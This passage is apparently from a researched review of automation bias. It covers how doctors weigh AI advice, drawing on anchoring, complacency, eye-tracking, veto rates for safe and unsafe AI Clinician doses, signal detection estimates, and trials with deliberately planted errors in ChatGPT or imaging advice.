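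A simpler theory is that the number itself stays in the mind. In one experiment, people who had copied out pages of numbers around 4,500 gave higher estimates of how many students at a university would develop cancer than people who had copied words. But Mussweiler and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because what the number measures also matters. Comparing the height of the Brandenburg Gate with a figure affects later estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. By the same logic, a label of 80% for pneumonia should raise the doctor's estimate for pneumonia more than her estimate for a broken rib.

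Careful thought should weaken anchoring if people anchor because they stop thinking too early, but it can strengthen anchoring if they retrieve mainly the facts that fit, because it produces more of those facts. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments in which anchoring was stronger among people who had more information, and among people in a sad mood, which tends to make thinking more thorough. A conscientious doctor with a long set of notes could therefore be more at risk than a hurried one. The pathologists in Rosbach's study may have relied more on the AI under time pressure, which would suggest the opposite, but the evidence was weak.

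Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) reduced anchoring in two studies by having people consider the opposite (*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*). For the doctor, this would mean listing reasons why the diagnosis might not be pneumonia, which could remind her of the sudden pain. The result fits selective retrieval well, but it doesn't rule out a lack of effort as the cause of anchoring, since finding counterarguments also requires going back to the evidence.

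Gaube and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to the physicians in their study, who saw a suggested diagnosis with each X-ray and often failed to dismiss it when it was wrong. The suggestion may have anchored them and then drawn their attention to features that fit it. However, the researchers recorded only diagnoses and ratings, so they couldn't tell what the physicians had looked at or remembered.

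### Checking less

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains automation bias and complacency, the habit of monitoring a machine too little, in terms of attention. People have limited attention, so they are tempted to pay less of it to a machine that is nearly always right. Skipping a check usually does no harm, so they may skip more. The experiments reviewed in the paper found complacency when people had to divide their attention between the machine and other tasks.

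With six patients waiting, the doctor in the example glances at the box, sees some haze, agrees and closes the image without examining the tops of the lungs. If a colleague later asked how she had ruled out a pneumothorax, she would have no reasoning to recall, because she never considered one. Her report might repeat the software's wording.

If this is what happens, we would expect doctors to read faster with the software and look at less of the image outside the box, especially when they are busy or the software has been right for a while. Selective retrieval could also leave parts of the image unexamined, but wouldn't necessarily save time.

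*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) measured where three radiologists looked on 180 chest X-rays. They first read all the images with boxes around suspected lesions, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers arranged the boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

On the 96 X-rays where a box correctly marked a lesion, the three radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer than they did without boxes. They also put more effort into the whole image, spending 4.9 seconds longer on it and covering 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. But all three used the boxes in the first session, so they may have been faster without them in the second because they knew the task or remembered some of the images. The gaze comparison also leaves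 out every X-ray on which the boxes were wrong, where less checking would do harm.

One of the three radiologists looks more like the hurried doctor. On 12 X-rays with an unmarked lesion and no false box elsewhere, this reader was right about eight when the boxes weren't in use and only about two when they were. On correctly marked images, the same reader took a median of 5.2 seconds with the boxes and covered 53% of the lungs, while the other two took 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74% and 86%. The reader was just as quick without the boxes, so they didn't create the habit of reading quickly, but they may have made it more dangerous.

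Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with those of Gommers and colleagues, who tracked radiologists' eye movements as they read mammograms. With AI support, those radiologists looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the breast, but were more accurate. Looking at less of an image can therefore be efficient when the advice is good, though the same habit becomes automation bias when the advice is wrong.

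### Learning from the software

The doctor may also move towards a diagnosis of pneumonia because the software's flag is evidence for it. Suppose she has read the X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The software flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 20% of those who don't, so a flag is four times as likely if the patient has it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies her odds by four to give 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. If the software flagged 60% of patients with pneumonia and 40% of those without, the probability would rise only to 39%.

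The calculation assumes that whatever might cause the software to make an error hasn't also misled her. If that is true, she can reasonably change her estimate without looking at the X-ray again or remembering anything new. Her description of the image would stay the same, whereas after selective retrieval she would probably say that the patch looked more like pneumonia. Ideally, she would record in her notes that the higher estimate is based partly on the software's output.

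Researchers can test whether people learn from advice by keeping the advice the same and changing its source. If learning explains the effect, a random number should have none, but a number from a wheel of fortune did. Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an experiment with trial judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average. The judges gave sentences almost eight months longer after a demand for 34 months than after a demand for 12, even though they knew a computer science student had made the demand.

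The results with clinicians are mixed. Palliative-care clinicians in Bruun's study gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from a tested algorithm, but information about the calculator's accuracy had no detectable effect on the GPs in Pálfi's. Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine chest X-rays with advice written by human experts. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

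The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it. But their diagnoses, like those of the other physicians, were about equally accurate whether or not the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. If the radiologists had weighed the advice by how good they thought it was, the AI label should have made wrong advice less harmful and correct advice less useful. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought.

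Doctors may also judge credibility by how the advice sounds. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the possibility that generative models worsen automation bias because their fluent, assured language makes their output seem more reliable than it is. None of the studies it identified tested this directly.

### Avoiding blame

A doctor can also record a diagnosis she doesn't believe because she fears being blamed for overruling the software. Suppose she searches the whole X-ray, decides the patch is a shadow and still thinks pneumonia is unlikely. The hospital stores the software's output, so she knows that if she overrules it and the man turns out to have pneumonia, the record will show that she ignored a warning. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can partly blame the software's recommendation. So she writes "possible pneumonia" and prescribes antibiotics.

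If a doctor follows a recommendation because she fears blame, her private estimate won't have changed, and the effect should weaken or disappear when nobody else can see the software's output. Fear of blame could even make doctors reject advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that a doctor who refuses to use AI tends to fall back on the usual standard of care, which is legally safer.

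In the QCancer experiment, GPs often changed their risk estimates but rarely changed their referral decisions, which is the reverse of defensive agreement. The patients were fictional, though, so nobody could have sued the GPs or complained. Experiments like this are poorly suited to detecting fear of blame, however common it may be in hospitals.

### What intensive-care doctors looked at

Nagendran and colleagues also tracked doctors' eyes in the simulated ward. The 19 doctors in their analysis wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two pointed at their pupils. The researchers counted fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the paper chart, the monitor, the mannequin and the AI screen. Each doctor saw safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice (extreme under-dosing or over-dosing) for two.

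The doctors averaged 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe (95% confidence interval 861 to 1,063) and 704 when it was safe (593 to 814). Nagendran and colleagues attribute the difference almost entirely to the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four explanations, such as the patient data that had contributed most to the recommendation. Fixations on these averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

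That is weak evidence that the doctors ignored the explanations when the advice was dangerous. Fixations on the explanations were 25% higher with unsafe advice than with safe advice, while fixations on the whole screen were 37% higher. The researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few doctors to detect a difference reliably. They also used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so closer reading might not have exposed the danger. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they had looked at them.

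Festor and colleagues report in their companion paper that doctors didn't look at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They interpret this as a sign that the doctors weren't investigating what was wrong with the recommendation, like a doctor in the X-ray example staring at "pneumonia, 80%" without going back to the image.

The doctors paid extra attention to unsafe advice, which is evidence against the simplest form of reduced checking, in which doctors accept whatever appears on the screen. They were also much more likely to say that they would block unsafe advice than safe advice. They didn't look further at the chart, which could mean that they saved effort on the next step. But each doctor had examined the patient and chosen doses just before the advice appeared, so they could compare it with what they remembered. Selective retrieval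 also happens in memory, where an eye-tracker can't detect it. The extra attention is also consistent with ordinary learning, because surprising advice from a system with a good record deserves a second look.

Nagendran and colleagues found no strong evidence of a correlation between the number of fixations and the weight doctors gave to safe or unsafe advice. This doesn't rule out a link between attention and influence. Some doctors may look for a long time because they are finding reasons to reject a dose, and others because they are persuading themselves to accept it. These opposite effects would cancel out in a correlation. With only 19 doctors, the study could also have missed a modest relationship.

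Blink rates suggest that fixation counts don't fully measure attention. People usually blink less when they concentrate. The doctors blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin, and about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations. They may have looked at the AI's output often without concentrating on it as hard, though blink rates also depend on how much there is to read.

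People can also miss something in plain view. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. A doctor could similarly look at a high blood pressure reading on a monitor and not connect it to the recommended dose.

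Only half of the 38 doctors in the simulated ward produced usable gaze data, partly because the glasses couldn't always detect their pupils. Senior doctors made up 55% of all participants but only 32% of those with gaze data, so the gaze results describe mainly junior doctors, who may check advice differently from experienced ones. Festor and colleagues nevertheless say there was no evidence that the missing data biased the sample, and the proportion of men hardly changed.

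## Do doctors reject unsafe advice more often than safe advice?

Intensive-care physicians in the simulated ward rejected unsafe advice far more often than safe advice. At the end of each trial, Festor and colleagues asked them whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if it were about to be given to the patient automatically. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. There wasn't the same contrast in the doses they prescribed themselves, which changed after both kinds of advice.

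### Six patients with two possible recommendations

The researchers wrote a safe and an unsafe recommendation for each of the six patients. Each physician saw one recommendation per patient, four safe and two unsafe, which gave 152 safe and 76 unsafe trials in total. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust in the system, and the order of the others varied.

| Patient | Safe fluid (ml/h) | Safe noradrenaline (mcg/kg/min) | Unsafe fluid (ml/h) | Unsafe noradrenaline (mcg/kg/min) |
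|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 50, pneumonia | 900 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Woman, 84, urinary infection | 70 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Woman, 42, new infection while on a ventilator | 50 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Man, 63, perforated colon | 236 | 0.38 | 20 | 0 |
| Woman, 33, infected heart valves | 30 | 0.02 | 278 | 0.47 |
| Man, 29, infection destroying soft tissue | 0 | 0.19 | 377 | 0.02 |

The unsafe advice for the man with pneumonia would nearly stop his fluids while he was still in shock. For the woman with infected heart valves, both unsafe doses are too high. That much noradrenaline would make her heart pump against more resistance and worsen the fluid buildup already in her lungs.

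"Unsafe" here means a dose so extreme that most specialists would object to it. Festor and colleagues had taken this approach in their 2022 work on the AI Clinician, which defined four hazards, including giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure and giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Before the simulated-ward experiment, the researchers tested the new cases on specialists who weren't taking part. According to Nagendran and colleagues, these specialists agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

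After seeing a recommendation, the physicians rated how much they agreed with it, gave their own doses again, and then answered the question about stopping it. The researchers asked about agreement and stopping separately because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. They explained this difference to the physicians beforehand.

### The stop rates

Physicians stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and about 44 of the 152 safe ones (29%, 21% to 37%). The statistical test treats all 228 answers as independent, although each physician gave six of them. The intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow, but that couldn't account for a gap of 54 percentage points.

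The paper's abstract reports a wider gap, 92% for unsafe advice against 29% for safe advice. The 92% includes trials in which the physician would not have stopped the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, which the researchers think would most likely have led to its rejection. The 29% includes no such requests. Physicians also asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so counting those requests would raise the figure for safe advice to between 36% and 65%, depending on how often the same physician both stopped the advice and asked for help. The gap would then be between 27 and 56 points. The comparison of 83% with 29% is the better one to quote because both figures come from the same question.

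Experience made little visible difference to how often physicians stopped unsafe recommendations. Those with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79%, and those with more stopped 83%. Festor and colleagues call this a non-significant trend, but the standard errors are 7 and 6 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Previous experience with AI had no detectable effect on the main results. The physicians who missed the most unsafe recommendations had tended to choose initial doses further from their colleagues' average, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

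The 29% veto rate for safe advice is surprisingly high, given how often specialists had agreed with the labels. Some of these vetoes may reflect ordinary disagreement rather than mistakes, since physicians varied widely in the doses they chose before seeing any advice. A physician who had just prescribed 300 ml an hour for the man with pneumonia could reasonably want to block an automatic 900. The physicians also knew that nobody had evaluated the system prospectively, and stopping a recommendation in a simulation had no consequences.

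### The doses moved after unsafe advice too

The physicians changed their doses even after unsafe advice, so they did not simply discard the recommendations they considered dangerous. Fluid doses shifted by an average of 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.01 mcg/kg/min after safe advice and 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

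These results look contradictory, since unsafe advice moved one drug less, moved the other much more, and yet had about the same weight. But the same weight produces a larger shift when the recommendation is further away. Nagendran and colleagues report how far the final doses still were from the recommendations, and adding the shift to that remaining distance gives a rough estimate of the original gap:

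| Drug and advice | Average shift | Distance left | Estimated original gap | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, safe (ml/h) | 80 | 171 | 251 | 0.32 |
| Fluid, unsafe (ml/h) | 40 | 155 | 195 | 0.21 |
| Vasopressor, safe (mcg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Vasopressor, unsafe (mcg/kg/min) | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

For vasopressors, the unsafe recommendations were more than seven times as far from the physicians' first doses as the safe ones were. Physicians who moved a fifth of the way toward each recommendation would therefore have changed their doses far more after unsafe advice.

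The estimates are crude. The shifts come from all 38 physicians, but the remaining distances come from the 19 with usable eye-tracking data. The calculation also assumes that everyone moved towards the advice without passing it. In addition, dividing an average shift by an average gap isn't the same as averaging the weights. Rounding alone means the weight for safe vasopressor advice could be between about 0.1 and 0.3. Still, the estimates show that the three findings are compatible.

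These results also cast doubt on Festor and colleagues' suggestion that unsafe advice had less influence because it was further from what physicians usually do. This can't explain the vasopressor results, where unsafe advice produced the larger shift. It doesn't fit the fluid results well either, because the unsafe doses seem to have been closer to the physicians' first doses than the safe ones were. The safe advice for the man with pneumonia, at 900 ml an hour, may be part of the reason.

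A physician can reject a recommendation and still move her own prescription towards it. Suppose she first prescribes 0.10 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline for the 84-year-old woman, then sees the unsafe recommendation of 0.75. She says she would stop it, but she raises her own dose to 0.23, a fifth of the way towards the recommendation. The patient avoids the most dangerous dose but still gets more than twice what the physician first intended. If the physician had instead seen the safe recommendation of 0.09 and given it the same weight, her dose would have stayed at about 0.10.

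An average shift of 0.08 exceeds the safe dose of noradrenaline for three of the six patients. Some of the physicians who changed their doses most may have wanted a senior colleague to check the dose before anyone gave it. Others may have changed their doses only because the researchers asked twice, but this wouldn't explain why vasopressor doses changed so much more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

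The experiment provides no clear evidence that physicians discounted unsafe advice when choosing their own doses, although the lack of a significant difference in weight doesn't prove that the weights were equal. The GPs who used the cancer risk calculator also did little to discount estimates far from their own. The best weight to give a plainly dangerous recommendation is close to zero, so similar weights for safe and unsafe advice are not reassuring.

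### How well could the physicians tell safe from unsafe?

A physician who stopped every recommendation would catch all the unsafe ones, so the 83% means little without the 29%. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, combines the two rates. It assumes that how dangerous a recommendation seems to the physician varies from case to case along a bell curve. The curve for unsafe recommendations has the same shape as the curve for safe ones, but a higher average. The physician stops any recommendation that seems more dangerous than some threshold.

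The sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it, then:

d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 − (−0.55) = 1.5

A d′ of 0 would mean that the physicians couldn't distinguish safe from unsafe advice at all. With a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold exactly halfway between the two centres, they would stop 77% of unsafe recommendations and 23% of safe ones. Their actual threshold was about 0.2 standard deviations lower, so they leaned slightly towards stopping recommendations, which is sensible if giving a dangerous dose is worse than blocking an acceptable one.

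This calculation is only an illustration, because it pools the answers of 38 people who probably had different thresholds. Suppose two physicians each have a d′ of 2, but one stops 98% of unsafe recommendations and 50% of safe ones, while the other stops 50% of unsafe recommendations and 2% of safe ones. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of 1.3. The typical physician may therefore have been better at telling unsafe advice from safe advice than the pooled d′ implies.

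### When unsafe advice is rare

Physicians stopped 107 recommendations in the experiment, and about 63 of them (59%) were unsafe by the researchers' labels. This percentage depends on how often the system gives unsafe advice, which was a third of the time here. It would be much lower for a system that seldom gave unsafe advice, even if the physicians judged each recommendation just as well.

Suppose that 1% of recommendations are unsafe and the stop rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 recommendations:

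| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 83 | 2,871 | 2,954 |
| Not stopped | 17 | 7,029 | 7,046 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 2.8% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe, so physicians would veto about 36 recommendations for each dangerous dose they caught. The vetoes would still reduce the number of unsafe recommendations that got through from 100 to 17.

The real AI Clinician provides a rough guide to how often recommendations might be unsafe in practice. In the researchers' 2022 study, which tested it on past intensive-care records, it chose a dose that met one of their four definitions of a hazard at 20,079 of 984,269 data points, or about 2%. Retraining it with a penalty for such choices reduced the rate only to 1.9%. If 2% of recommendations were unsafe, about 6% of the recommendations that doctors stopped would be unsafe.

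Physicians who kept overruling acceptable advice might become more reluctant to overrule any advice. In the signal detection model, if they raised their threshold until they stopped only 5% of safe recommendations, they would also stop only about 45% of unsafe ones. If 1% of recommendations were unsafe, about 8% of their vetoes would then stop a dangerous dose, but they would miss more than half of the dangerous doses. To reduce unnecessary vetoes without missing more unsafe advice, physicians would have to become better at distinguishing safe advice from unsafe advice.

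### How far the stop rates apply to real wards

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, so Nagendran and colleagues say the experiment gives a lower bound on how often doctors would accidentally follow dangerous advice. Even with these doses, physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through. They would probably miss a larger share of less obvious errors. In the model, if errors seemed half as far from safe advice as those in the experiment, physicians with the same threshold would stop 58% of them. Each smaller error might do less harm, but a real system could make many more of them.

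Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, which could also have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be of a system that had been right for months. A physician who has just seen a recommendation for 0.75 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline is likely to check the next one more carefully. This could have raised the stop rate for both safe and unsafe advice.

Careful judgement was easier in the simulated ward than it usually is in a hospital. There was no time limit, and the physicians in the eye-tracking analysis spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient, with no others waiting. The researchers also explicitly asked each time whether the physician would stop the recommendation. On a real ward, a doctor would often have to think of that question herself, perhaps while dealing with another patient's emergency.

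Other features of the setting could have made the decisions harder. Intensive-care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose until the patient reaches it. In the simulation, they had to name exact hourly doses, and they couldn't check later how the patient had responded or change other parts of the treatment, such as sedation or antibiotics. The researchers used one simulation suite and recruited partly by advertising to a local hospital trust in London, so doctors elsewhere might respond differently.

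The experiment also had no agreed correct dose, so the researchers couldn't count negative consultations or say whether the physicians' final doses were better than their first ones. The safety labels depend on expert opinion, which doesn't always match what doctors do. The study's definition of hazardous treatment includes giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is very low, but clinicians did this at 54% of the very-low-pressure data points in the records that the researchers used in 2022. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the decisions labelled unsafe may therefore have been deliberate and reasonable.

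### Better advice can look wrong

Systems like the AI Clinician are meant to improve on current treatment, so they must sometimes recommend something doctors wouldn't have chosen. Festor and colleagues call the result a "mysterious oracle dilemma": the advice improves outcomes on average but is occasionally poor, and the doctor has no context for judging whether a particular recommendation is good.

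A doctor who rejects advice because it differs greatly from her own judgement will block improved doses as well as dangerous ones. The AI Clinician, for example, tends to recommend less fluid than human clinicians give. If it recommends much less than a doctor usually gives, she can't tell from the dose alone whether it is dangerously low or would protect the patient from harmful excess fluid.

The experiment couldn't measure how often doctors reject advice that is unusual but better, because the researchers had no way to establish that a dose was better. They chose safe recommendations that specialists would accept and unsafe ones that most would not. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a system's recommendations were unusual improvements and doctors rejected them as often as they rejected the unsafe doses. Among 10,000 recommendations with 1% unsafe, doctors would reject 83 of the 100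 unsafe doses and 830 of the 1,000 improvements. The net effect on patients would depend on how much harm each unsafe dose would have done and how much benefit each improvement would have brought.

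## When do doctors follow wrong advice?

In the simulated ward, physicians would have let through about one in six of the extreme doses. Doctors have done much worse with less obvious errors. In one experiment, radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses that came with chest X-rays. In another, inexperienced radiologists misclassified four out of five mammograms when the software suggested the wrong category.

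Several differences between the experiments could explain this. In the image-reading studies, the errors were plausible, the readers had little to check them against, and some readers had little expertise, all of which would make it harder to tell wrong advice from right. Some systems had also been right many times before they were wrong, which may have led doctors to trust them. A doctor who trusts a system may accept a recommendation even after noticing that it looks odd.

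### Noticing an error and rejecting it

The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) helps separate these two problems. Each physician read eight X-rays, each with a short patient history, a suggested diagnosis and the findings behind it. The researchers randomly chose two of the diagnoses to be wrong, and the other six were right. The physician could agree, agree with a slight modification, or disagree and type in another diagnosis. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as correct whatever the physician typed instead, so the study may overstate how well physicians did with wrong advice.

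Of the 138 radiologists, 38 accepted both wrong diagnoses, 39 rejected both, and 61 accepted one, so radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses overall. Of the 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians, 53 accepted both and 22 rejected both. Overall, these physicians accepted 62% of the wrong diagnoses.

Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses as susceptible to wrong advice. But with only two wrong diagnoses to judge, many physicians would accept both by chance. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each one, about 34 would accept both, compared with the 38 who did. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 49, compared with the 53 who did. These numbers provide little evidence that some doctors are especially gullible, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would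 accept both.

Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and 38 points higher among the other physicians. It follows that they rejected roughly 10% and 25% of the right diagnoses, respectively. The signal detection model then gives a sensitivity for each group, which can be set beside the one for the intensive-care physicians:

| Group | Wrong or unsafe advice rejected | Right or safe advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
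|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care physicians | 83% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Radiologists | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 38% | 25% | 0.4 |

By this measure, the radiologists distinguished right from wrong diagnoses almost as well as the intensive-care physicians distinguished safe from unsafe doses. The radiologists accepted more bad advice mainly because they rejected less advice overall. If the intensive-care physicians had been as reluctant to reject advice, they would have stopped only about 54% of the unsafe doses. The internal and emergency physicians, by contrast, could hardly tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

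The comparison is rough, because it pools people with different thresholds and the tasks in the two experiments differed. Intensive-care physicians only had to say that they would stop a dose, while physicians in the X-ray study had to think of another diagnosis and type it in. They did this in an online survey that took 10 to 15 minutes and offered entry to a raffle as payment, so some may have accepted a diagnosis they doubted because that was easier. Physicians in both groups felt less confident when their final diagnosis was wrong, so at least some seem to have had doubts they didn't act on.

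### Plausible errors

Gaube and colleagues designed their wrong diagnoses to be believable. A panel of radiologists selected the cases, and six more radiologists checked that both the right and the wrong advice was plausible. Each wrong diagnosis came with a description of X-ray features that would have supported it if they had been there. The intensive-care researchers instead chose doses that most specialists would find alarming.

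Neither experiment tested whether doctors catch glaring errors more often than plausible ones. The intensive-care physicians saw no mildly wrong doses, and the radiologists saw no absurd diagnoses. The studies also differed in specialty, task and much else, so comparing them can't show how much plausibility matters.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer 25 multiple-choice questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. They found that the misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy. According to EndoAI (2026), a news report on the trial, these explanations had the same length and format as the correct ones and often started from true premises.

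The students had not yet started their main clinical rotations and had very little knowledge that could help them reject a false explanation. Those who saw no explanation got 21% of the questions right, about what they would get by guessing among five options. Correct explanations did not significantly improve scores, though they should have helped a great deal if students were simply deferring to the AI. Something about the misleading explanations, other than their coming from an AI, therefore seems to have convinced students.

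### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test how such errors affect qualified doctors. They described it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

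Researchers recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, in person or over a video link. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and could choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

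The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the chatbot's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for clinically significant errors that were subtle but that a trained doctor could identify.

Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in then scored the answers. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps:

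| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of an error, because the two groups received identical recommendations in three of them. The whole difference would then come from the three altered cases, where the reasoning score would have been about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Only participants who read the planted errors could have been misled by them, so their scores on the altered cases may have dropped by close to 40 points.

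Scores also varied much more in the group that received errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. This could be because some physicians noticed an error and lost few points, while others based their whole answer on it.

Gaube and colleagues suggested that doctors might rely less on AI if they received its advice only when they asked for it. Qazi's physicians had that choice, and the AI's errors still did considerable damage. But the trial can't show whether the choice helped, because no group received the advice automatically. Twenty hours of training didn't make these physicians immune to the errors either. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken the course.

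Newer models have replaced ChatGPT-4o since the trial. This matters less than it would in a test of the chatbot's accuracy, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A newer model would presumably make fewer errors, but the trial did not test whether doctors would be better at catching the ones that remained.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, and neither did the chest X-ray experiment. Both therefore compare wrong advice with right advice, which makes wrong advice look more harmful than a comparison with no advice would. Suppose a physician would be right 75% of the time on her own, 90% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 40 points, but wrong advice lowered her accuracy by only 25 points, and the other 15 come from the help that right advice gave her.

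Studies that measured clinicians' unaided performance have found that wrong AI advice can make them less accurate. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with a systematically biased AI, meaning its errors followed a pattern. Clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with the AI, below their unaided level. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

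### What the doctor can check

A doctor can reject a wrong recommendation more easily if other information in front of her contradicts it. The intensive-care physicians had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, and they could easily see the blood pressure on the monitor.

A doctor reading a chest X-ray has the image and a few lines of history, and the evidence against a wrong diagnosis may be in a part of the image she wouldn't normally study. The eight cases in Gaube's experiment differed in where this evidence was. The researchers randomly assigned the advice each physician saw for each case, so they could compare right and wrong advice on the same X-ray. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in all eight cases, though by very different amounts.

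In one case, physicians did fairly well even with wrong advice. Wrong advice hurt their accuracy far more in two cases that the researchers had chosen because the disease was where doctors often miss it, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. A physician who didn't know to look there would have found nothing to contradict the suggested diagnosis. Another case was difficult whether the advice was right or wrong, perhaps because overlapping ribs looked like a nodule. Physicians could have resolved it by magnifying the image and adjusting the contrast, which takes extra work.

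These differences fit the idea that doctors follow wrong advice when they can't easily check it. But the cases also involved different diseases, and the wrong diagnosis may have been more convincing for some than for others. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. A cleaner test would show all the doctors the same X-ray and the same wrong diagnosis, and give half of them a test result that contradicts the diagnosis.

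*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research outside this experiment in which people deferred more as advice became harder to verify. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes a related explanation for why AI seems to help more with some tasks than with others. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on an image by looking at it, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis of a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis from scratch. The review presents this as an untested hypothesis. It would help explain why Qazi's physicians missed errors that a trained doctor was supposed to be able to identify, even though they had the full written case and other resources. They had 75 minutes for six cases, or an average of 12.5 minutes to read each one, form a view and check the chatbot's reasoning.

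When software fails to mark a finding, doctors have no mark to check, so easily checked output doesn't protect against omission errors. In a 2026 mammography study, readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they read without it.

### A system that has been right before

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a newly developed AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. To make the system look credible, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

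The radiologists followed many of the 12 wrong suggestions. However, all 27 had first seen the same 10 correct ones, so the experiment can't show whether starting with correct suggestions made any difference. Testing this would require a second group that saw errors from the beginning.

The chest X-ray study suggests that doctors can follow wrong advice without first seeing a long run of right advice. Its cases appeared in random order, so about a quarter of the physicians would have received a wrong diagnosis on their first X-ray, and nobody saw more than six right ones. They still accepted half or more of the wrong diagnoses. They had reason to trust the source, though, because the researchers had told them that it performed as well as experts in the field. Everyone received this assurance, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist, so the study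 tested the effect of the label but not of the assurance.

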